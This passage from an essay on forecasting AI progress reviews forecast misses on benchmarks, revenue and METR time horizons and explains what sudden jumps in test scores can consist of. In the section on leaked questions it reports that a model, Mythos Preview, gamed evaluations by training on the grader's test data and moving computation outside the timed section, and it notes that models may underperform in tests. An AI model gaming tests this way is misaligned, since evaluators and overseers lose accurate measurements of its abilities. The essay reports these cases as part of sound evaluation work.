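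Respondents had plausible reasons to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified, since laboratories were competing on the test and its tasks suited the newest models. Epoch AI couldn't explain why scores stopped near 81%, thought it might be chance, and concluded that forecasters as a group shouldn't update much. That may be too lenient. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the same error in AI 2027, the group's detailed scenario from April 2025. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. A shared mistake becomes more likely when two sets of forecasters are too high on the same test, although the second error is weaker evidence than it seems because they belong to the same community.

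Revenue was the largest surprise, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old figure. The same growth from the correct starting point gives $21.8 billion, while actual revenue reached 4.8 times the end-of-2024 total. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated input accounts for almost half of the error. Epoch AI attributed more of the error to underestimated growth, because it assumed that respondents would have multiplied the corrected figure by three at most.

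Some of that growth was foreseeable too. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, as the AI Futures Project noted in August 2026. A forecaster who multiplied Anthropic's $0.9 billion by ten and OpenAI's $5.5 billion by three would have predicted a combined $25.5 billion. However, the idea of forecasting the companies separately comes more easily with hindsight, and nobody could have been sure that tenfold growth would continue.

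Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI treats the 30% as an underestimate and says that respondents doubted models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. That reasoning was wrong, but the 30% was no more a miss than FiveThirtyEight's 30% for Trump. The average logarithmic penalty for the three forecasts is 0.72, against 0.69 for someone who said 50% each time, but three questions are too few to distinguish the two.

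### Ajeya Cotra's 24-hour forecast

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A system's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any system would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

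When Cotra forecast AI time horizons for December 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up recently. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra now guessed that the best models would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

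The measurement alone didn't justify such a large change. Growth from five hours to 24 over the period would have put the horizon at nearly seven hours when Opus 4.6 came out, and METR's 95% interval for the model, 5.3 to 66 hours, included seven. Few tasks in the test were long enough to challenge the model, and for some of those METR had only guessed how long a human would need. Cotra knew this and didn't take the 12 hours literally. She relied more on the model having solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and on examples of AI agents writing a web browser and a C compiler.

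If her January forecast was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it implied about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, yet seven weeks later her central guess was a horizon above 100 hours.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and this is the 50% horizon, the result equals Cotra's 80th percentile. At that doubling rate, the horizon would reach about 52 hours by 31 December, near her 90th percentile. Her January forecast would then have been low but not a miss, and her March revision would have gone too far.

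The comparison is loose because METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks by then. Still, the forecast she publicly abandoned after seven weeks may prove the better of the two.

Cotra had also made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, in five pairs. In each pair, she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about 20%, so if her forecasts were well calibrated, about five of the ten would be expected to come true. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI systems had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. They had arguably also produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, which she had given about a 20% chance, although some readers doubted that they could write the paper. They were still far from being able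 to organise a wedding.

That makes about four in seven months. She judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, mostly because of mathematics. But she chose not to automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme developments, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify. Such tasks are also easier for AI, which biased her sample towards early successes.

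### Testing for a break in 2024

In January, Cotra couldn't tell whether the recent faster growth was a lasting change. Statisticians call such a change a *structural break*, and Epoch AI has tested for one in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record on the index when they came out. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to those 17 points, then fitted two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

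Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters. Epoch AI used two standard formulas:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of observations, and *L* the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower values are better.

| | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
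| Two lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI reports a likelihood ratio of 5.7 between the two models, a rough estimate obtained by raising *e* to half the difference in BIC. A reviewer who had given a break a 20% chance should raise that to 59%.

Even this ratio may overstate the evidence. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the best one, but the formula counts the date as only one parameter. Such a search will find an apparent break even in data from a steady trend, so statisticians often count the date as more than one. Each extra parameter divides the ratio by √17, or about 4.1, so counting the date as two would cut it to 1.4. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two lines had the better BIC about 80% of the time, and the 90% interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI didn't compare the break with a smoothly accelerating curve.

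A second study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used a stricter test. Researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures, predicted the later data, and repeated this as the early period grew longer. Because the curves were judged on data they had not been fitted to, a curve could not do well just by matching the early data closely. On three measures (the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), a single straight line predicted less accurately than the best alternative. The best fit overall was two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

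The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no speedup. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, which isn't how laboratories have been training them. But WeirdML had only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speedup would have been hard to detect. The three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error.

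The evidence for a break is good now, but a post-mortem also has to establish when forecasters could have seen it. By the end of 2024, only five of the 17 record-setting models had come out after the break. Two of those, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, were reasoning models and accounted for about 10 of the 15 points gained since April. A careful forecaster could have read that as a one-off jump. By August 2025, four more models had set records, and the index had risen about 12 points a year since o1, which was slower than the jump but still well above the old trend. Forecasters then had less reason to expect a return to the old pace, though Epoch AI hadn't yet published its analysis and they would have had to piece this together from separate benchmarks.

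There may have been a second break since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal version of a capabilities index. Its central estimate was a 1.9-fold speedup, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), but other assumptions about how hard the questions were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and a speedup of 1.1 would hardly be a break. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

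METR's time horizons don't clearly show a second break. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that they had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from threefold before, and forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal reported in November, so growth on that measure had neither slowed nor sped up. Both results could be right, since the evidence for a second break comes from a single company's internal models, and a rate fitted to several years of data would be slow to show a recent change.

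### The misses in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, began making forecasts in August 2025 for LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who forecast AI progress. He reviewed his forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and AI systems reached 53% a year early.

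The AI Digest survey helps separate the flaw from the bad luck in Todd's FrontierMath forecast. Its respondents had at least seven months' less information than Todd, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. That was a gain of 16 points in a year from a starting score of 24%, and another 16 would have brought the score to 56% by the end of 2026. About 24 points of Todd's 62-point error therefore came from forecasting less progress than the evidence supported. A straight-line forecast would also have missed the other 38 points. The split is rough, partly because FrontierMath scores depend on how the test is run.

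Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also mistakenly judged gains in percentage points, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. When a score is low and progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

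He wrote both explanations after the event, but they are more than excuses. The first was a sensible response to real uncertainty, though a forecaster unsure which of two trends will hold should publish an interval wide enough to cover both, and the score fell outside his. The second was an error he could have found at any time. By his account, he had fixed both by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, which is evidence that he had identified real faults.

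His other LEAP forecasts did better. He expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach six hours by the end of 2026, and in October that still looked on track. Most of the panel had expected three hours, which the time horizon passed in April. In all, three of the five outcomes fell inside his intervals. If those were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would have an 8% chance of two or more misses in five independent forecasts; if they were 80% intervals, the chance would be 26%. His two misses were on related tests, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than two independent misses would be, even if the intervals were 90%.

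Nearly everyone seems to have underestimated how soon AI would solve a famous open problem. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that stature by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and having original insights.

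A median doesn't show how much probability was on early dates, so a median of 2054 may be less absurd than it sounds in retrospect. If the chance was the same every year, a forecaster with that median gave about a 4% chance to a solution by September 2026. Todd's 7% can shift the odds against his forecast by a factor of at most 14. Against a rival who had said 50%, the factor is 7, and a reviewer who began with a 5% chance of a flaw should end at 27%. Even if the solution holds up, one problem therefore isn't enough to show that the forecast was flawed. The reviewer also has to look at the reasoning. Todd assumed a gap between exercises and research that turned out to be much narrower than he thought.

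### A thousand people wrong together

That median came from more than a thousand researchers, but they were all forecasting the same event, so their forecasts were tested only once. If the errors of any two researchers had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of forecasts makes 1,000 forecasts equivalent to about two independent ones. Pooling the forecasts mostly cancels individual carelessness, leaving an error that nearly everyone shared. As with the central banks in 2022, the agreement doesn't show whether anyone could have avoided that error.

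Adding questions would do more than adding forecasters to separate misspecification from bad luck, but the mathematics questions aren't very independent. Reasoning models and training on problems with checkable answers probably explain the results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the open problems. If the correlation between misses is 0.5, three of them provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones.

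The AI Digest respondents forecast the 2025 FrontierMath result almost exactly, so the evidence available at the time did support faster progress than the LEAP panel expected. Todd also mentions Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but a reviewer would want to see his other forecasts before assessing his judgement.

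Revenue is a more independent check, since companies don't pay for benchmark scores. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The forecast was too low, as were those in mathematics, but by much less. Todd's median of $225 billion, for a somewhat wider group of companies, may turn out too high.

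### AI 2027 and the pace of events

AI 2027 is the best-known forecast that instead overestimated the pace of progress. In the scenario, AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026, its authors compared how fast each measure had moved with the scenario and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation was behind, as was the speedup AI gave to research on AI software.

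The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and the authors thought it wrong to give computing power so much weight. Progress on time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical run of their model and 66% as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

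By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used 75%. Progress may have sped up, but the project had also stopped counting its oldest predictions. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench Verified had gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. Dropping a low result raises an average, so some of the increase probably came from the change in method. The project disclosed the change, so readers can allow for it.

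Progress at 75% of the pace in AI 2027 isn't necessarily a miss, because AI 2027 was a scenario and its authors disagreed about how likely it was. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030. Todd describes the scenario as the authors' most likely path. When a forecaster thinks long delays are more plausible than equally large accelerations, the most likely date comes before the median, so events should run behind a scenario based on that date more than half the time.

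Later forecasts by the same group missed in the opposite direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in AI 2027. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They started looking for what was wrong with the model rather than calling the miss bad luck. They also changed their forecasts, and now expect AI that can replace human researchers sometime in 2027.

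This was a sensible reaction to a result with less than a 4% chance, but the result is only an estimate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. If the true speedup is near the bottom of that range, the model may have been fine.

AI Futures Project has revised its timelines in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Lifland's median was early 2032 in January 2026 and about 1.5 years earlier by April. FutureSearch's forecaster, who had been more sceptical from the start, moved only from 2032 to 2031.

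The size of a forecaster's revisions can help show whether these forecasters were overreacting to noise, like the operator who moves Deming's funnel after every drop. If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared revisions should on average add up to the reduction in the forecast's variance. Lifland's median moved about two years later and then 1.5 years earlier, so his squared revisions total 4 + 2.25 = 6.25. If his standard deviation was initially four years, or a variance of 16, those revisions are consistent with correct updating as long as his standard deviation has since narrowed to about three years. A forecaster who had claimed to know the date to within a year could not have justified revisions this large.

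AI 2027 did worst on politics. In the scenario, China centralises its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, which didn't happen. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, whose technical predictions held up while most of its political and cultural ones failed. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated how much Americans would worry about technology. Forecasters have no trend in politics comparable to the one they can extrapolate for computing power.

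### Real work at OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the capability forecasts were also far too high. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released about how AI performs on their own research work. He finds that, at 80% success, extrapolations from METR's test give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for the AI 2027 scenario are above 110. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

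Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the internal horizons were only about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the METR figure. Naam didn't have a direct measurement for it, so he converted scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. Todd wrote in October that an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of the year looked on track. If six hours is closer to the truth than 26.7, the ratio to OpenAI's figure falls from 133 to about 30.

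Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, for instance because the person who set them left something out. This matters a great deal at 80% success. Suppose nobody can do 15% of the tasks in a company's records. An AI system then has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, so the measured horizon covers only much shorter tasks. If the 80% horizon on possible tasks is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and success falls with task length along the usual logistic curve, the impossible tasks reduce the measured 80% horizon by another factor of five. A ratio of 30 would shrink to six.

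Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic and criticises the company for redacting METR's report.

Even a sixfold gap is large, and other evidence is consistent with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the results of METR's November update, which included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

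Revenue, however, is higher than AI 2027 predicted. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion. This doesn't refute Naam, because AI that can reliably handle only short pieces of real work may still be worth that much if people give it enough of them. But it's hard to argue from these figures that AI has improved only on benchmarks.

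Whether forecasters expected too much or too little therefore depends on which tasks are measured. Most of the LEAP panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. AI systems reached that horizon on METR's tasks in April, but for OpenAI's research work, three hours would have been about 15 times too high in September, by Naam's ratios.

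## What a sudden jump in AI test scores can consist of

A benchmark score depends on the AI system, the test and how the test was run. If a laboratory forecast a top score of 50% and the result is 80%, its staff need to find out which of these changed before they ask why nobody expected it. They can do this more easily than outside forecasters because they have the old models, the test questions and the records of each run.

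### Percentage points and log-odds

Scores move slowly near 0% and 100% even when a system improves steadily. The *log-odds* of a score *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), correct for this. They are 0 at a score of 50% and have no upper or lower limit.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
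| 80% to 94% | 14 | 1.37 |

Suppose a score starts at 5% and its log-odds rise by 1 every year. The next five scores are 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89%. The gain in the third year is 23 points, three times the gain in the first, although the log-odds rose by the same amount in both years.

To check for this, a laboratory can plot the earlier scores in log-odds and see whether the new one falls on a straight line. In the running example, the top score a year earlier was 30%. The forecaster expected the log-odds to rise by 0.85, but they rose by 2.23, 2.6 times as much. The rise in percentage points was 2.5 times the forecast, so the choice of scale does not explain this miss.

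### Tasks with many steps

A small gain in reliability per step can also produce a large jump in scores on long tasks. If a system has to get 20 steps right in a row and its errors are independent, its chance of success is *p*²⁰, where *p* is its chance of getting each step right. Raising *p* from 90% to 98% raises the chance of success from 12% to 67%.

The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, doing so in at least one of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with 85% reliability per step would have a 5% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, and one with 95% would have an 88% chance. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can sometimes go back and correct a mistake, so these figures are only a rough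 guide. But the calculation shows why testers should record how many steps each model completed, since that number may have been rising for a year before any model finished.

### The "emergent abilities" dispute

Researchers argued about jumps like these in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved quickly.

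In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might be an artefact of the chosen measure. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer with nine of its ten digits correct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that scores on smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of the answer, improve predictably with scale.

Later work doesn't fully support either side. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once a model's *pre-training loss*, its average error in predicting text, falls below a threshold. The threshold remained even with a smooth measure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how models, as they grow, improve steadily on some tasks, level off on others, and get worse on still others.

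*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly on a finer measure. In a post-mortem, the label matters less than whether the finer measure was available. Someone who needs the whole answer to be right will see a jump either way, but a laboratory that had tracked partial credit might have predicted it.

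### Tools, prompts and repeated attempts

The software around a model, called a *scaffold*, supplies its instructions and tools and limits how long it can work. A better scaffold can raise a score without any change in the model. Anthropic's April 2026 *system card* for Mythos Preview, a document that laboratories publish with a new model to describe their tests, includes a task in which a model tries to make a low-level program run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a speedup of 200 times as equivalent to eight hours of human work and 300 times as equivalent to 40 hours, so the same model fell short of the first threshold with the standard scaffold and passed the second with the experimental one.

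Mythos Preview reached 399 times with the standard scaffold, so on this task the new scaffold improved the older model's result slightly more than replacing the model did.

These figures are also noisy because they come from the best run. The older Opus 4.5 scored 252×, better than its successor on the same scaffold. Repeating a test can produce an apparent record by luck alone. During optimisation work at Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, and recorded 7.473 microseconds as its new best time when the stable median was about 7.58. The effect can be much larger on yes-or-no tasks. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

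A lab can separate these effects by running the old model with the new scaffold and the new model with the old scaffold, giving both the same number of attempts and computing power. If the old model's score also jumps, most of the gain came from the scaffold.

### Leaked questions

Some of the test questions may have leaked into a system's training data. Suppose the system would score 50% on unseen questions and gets every leaked one right. Leaks alone would raise its score to 80% only if 60% of the questions had leaked. If 10% had leaked, it would score 55%.

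The usual check is to test the model on new questions that are as difficult as the old ones. About 30 old and 30 new questions give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% at the same error rates takes about 860 of each. An older model, trained before the test was published, should do equally well on both sets. If it doesn't, the new questions are easier or harder than the old ones.

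Anthropic uses unpublished genetic sequences from the company Dyno Therapeutics in some of its biology tests, so models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers. On one of these tests, Mythos Preview's average score was higher than those of three-quarters of the human participants, so it can do well on problems it hasn't seen.

A model can also raise its score by cheating during the test. In a forecasting task, Anthropic caught Mythos Preview training its forecasting model on the test data that the grader used. In another task that measured a program's speed, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the part being timed. Fresh questions would not have prevented either. Anthropic found both by checking the records of every run, and it excluded the affected runs from the final scores. People also reviewed all the highest-scoring runs, where cheating would do the most damage.

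### Faulty questions and grading

Testers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that on Cybench, the cybersecurity test, it had marked some successful solutions as failures, and it warned that its corrected figures might differ from those it had published. It also found a bug that limited some models to 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) of working text when they could handle a million, and it reran its tests of Opus 4.6.

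If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten, a system that solves 89% of the problems scores about 80%. Fixing the grader raises the score by 9 points without any improvement in the system, so the laboratory should regrade the old models' answers before comparing them with the new ones. Errors in the answer key also limit how high a system can score honestly, so a sudden rise above that limit suggests that the key was corrected or leaked.

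### Models the public hasn't seen

Laboratories use new models internally before they release them, so outsiders may see steady progress as a series of jumps. METR (2026) recorded its observations of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model.

METR's November report on Anthropic included scores for such internal versions on Anthropic's capabilities index. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter dprkay compared two of these versions with public models that had the same dates on METR's graph. The gaps were 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

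Adding the internal models changes the shape of the trend, even though gaps of three weeks are small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no change in pace. With the internal models included, that explanation no longer works, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9. dprkay thinks there was both a step and a speedup, and fits the data with a step at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Reviewers can avoid part of the problem by dating every model the same way, such as by the end of its training.

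### Real gains in ability

Some of the improvement in Mythos Preview was clearly real. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software. Anthropic gave each model one attempt at each of its 1,507 tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 67% while Mythos Preview scored 83%. That difference is about ten times its standard error, so luck on individual tasks can't explain it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

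Anthropic also tested whether a few lucky finds were behind the model's success at attacking the Firefox browser. Almost every successful attack used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without them, apparently because it had been wasting its time on two bugs it could recognise but not exploit.)

A real gain can also be too large for the test to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, but they could not rule out a larger advance. Models may also underperform in tests, so part of a measured jump can come from earlier scores that understated their ability.

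Suppose the new system in the running example scores 65%, not 80%, on fresh questions with last year's scaffold and the corrected grader. That is the top of the forecaster's 90% interval, so the forecast of the model's ability was only just consistent with the result. But the forecast was about the highest score any system would get, and people improve scaffolds every year. The forecaster should have allowed for those improvements, and reviewers should look for the flaw in how the forecast handled them instead of in the assumed pace of model improvement.

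### Predictions from smaller models

Laboratories can train a series of small models to predict how well a large one will perform before they train it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the usual two-stage method. Researchers first use the small models to estimate how a smooth measure, such as the probability a model gives to correct answers, improves with training computation. Then they estimate how benchmark accuracy depends on that measure. The paper instead proposes a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training computation.

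The second stage, from loss to accuracy, can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in the pre-training loss, with log-odds equal to 20 × (2.00 − loss). A laboratory that predicts a loss of 2.00 will forecast 50% accuracy. If the loss turns out to be 1.93, accuracy will be 80%, so a 3.5% error in the loss produces a 30-point error in accuracy. After a jump, the laboratory should check the loss first. If it predicted the loss correctly, the error came from the step from loss to accuracy, or from something that changed after pre-training.

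*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) summarises earlier work in which predictions of task performance were much noisier than predictions of loss, although simple formulas often worked under controlled conditions. It also cites a finding that training models on the test tasks, or similar ones, can make their scores look more predictable.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* predicts test scores with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. Both are much smaller than an error of 30 points, but they are averages over publicly available models, and a laboratory training a much larger model has more reason to worry about the worst case.

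### Trend checks in system cards

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began checking whether each new model departs from the trend. It combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks into its own version of Epoch AI's index, using *item response theory*, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. The scale is in log-odds, which largely removes the problem of percentage points. Like Epoch AI, Anthropic then fits two straight lines to the scores of the record-setting models, and it divides the second slope by the first.

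The ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. A range this wide is to be expected with so few models. Suppose the true pace is 15 points a year and luck adds 3 points to the latest score. If the second line covers only the last four months, it rises 8 points instead of 5, for a ratio of 1.6. If it covers a full year, it rises 18 points instead of 15, for a ratio of 1.2.

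Anthropic also recalculated the index 100 times, using a random 80% of the benchmarks each time, to estimate the uncertainty in each score. It was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details confidential. Its technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, partly because testing ideas also takes computing power. It also looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own and found them overstated.

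In September, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the index, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The score was above the historical line but roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, and Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration. The interval is nearly 11 points wide, or about four and a half months of progress at 29 points a year, so the check could easily have missed a modest change. The newer trend was also a more lenient baseline, because a score that would have stood out against the old trend now counted as normal. A laboratory that keeps updating its baseline could overlook a gradual acceleration, so it was sensible of Anthropic to report both comparisons.

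Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace that it could attribute to AI. METR's estimate in November that progress had sped up 1.9-fold doesn't necessarily contradict this. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which is less than a doubling.

The results also depend on whose models and which benchmarks go into the index. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's public index, which combines 37 benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier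 scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Testing the models on new questions could help separate the two. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's old models should do better on the new questions than those scores imply, while its latest models should do about as well as expected.

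## How to run a post-mortem

A post-mortem starts with a dated record of the forecast, made before the outcome is known, because nobody can go back later and find out what the forecaster believed at the time.

### Before the outcome

1. Write down the full predictive distribution. A median and an interval don't show the shape of the tails, on which the verdict depended in the benchmark example.
2. Record the inputs, with a plausible range and a source for each. Reviewers can then replace them later and see what the forecaster knew.
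3. List the rival models and give each a probability. The forecaster can't have chosen a rival on this list to fit the result.
4. Say exactly how someone will measure the outcome, and which results will trigger a review. Include a few forecasts picked at random as well as the misses, because a reviewer who sees only misses can't tell which habits cause them.

### After the outcome

5. Check the outcome and the way testers measured it. A faulty score can lead people to repair a sound method.
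6. Calculate how much probability the forecast gave to a result at least this extreme. Do this before anyone proposes a cause, so that nobody adjusts the size of the surprise to suit an explanation.
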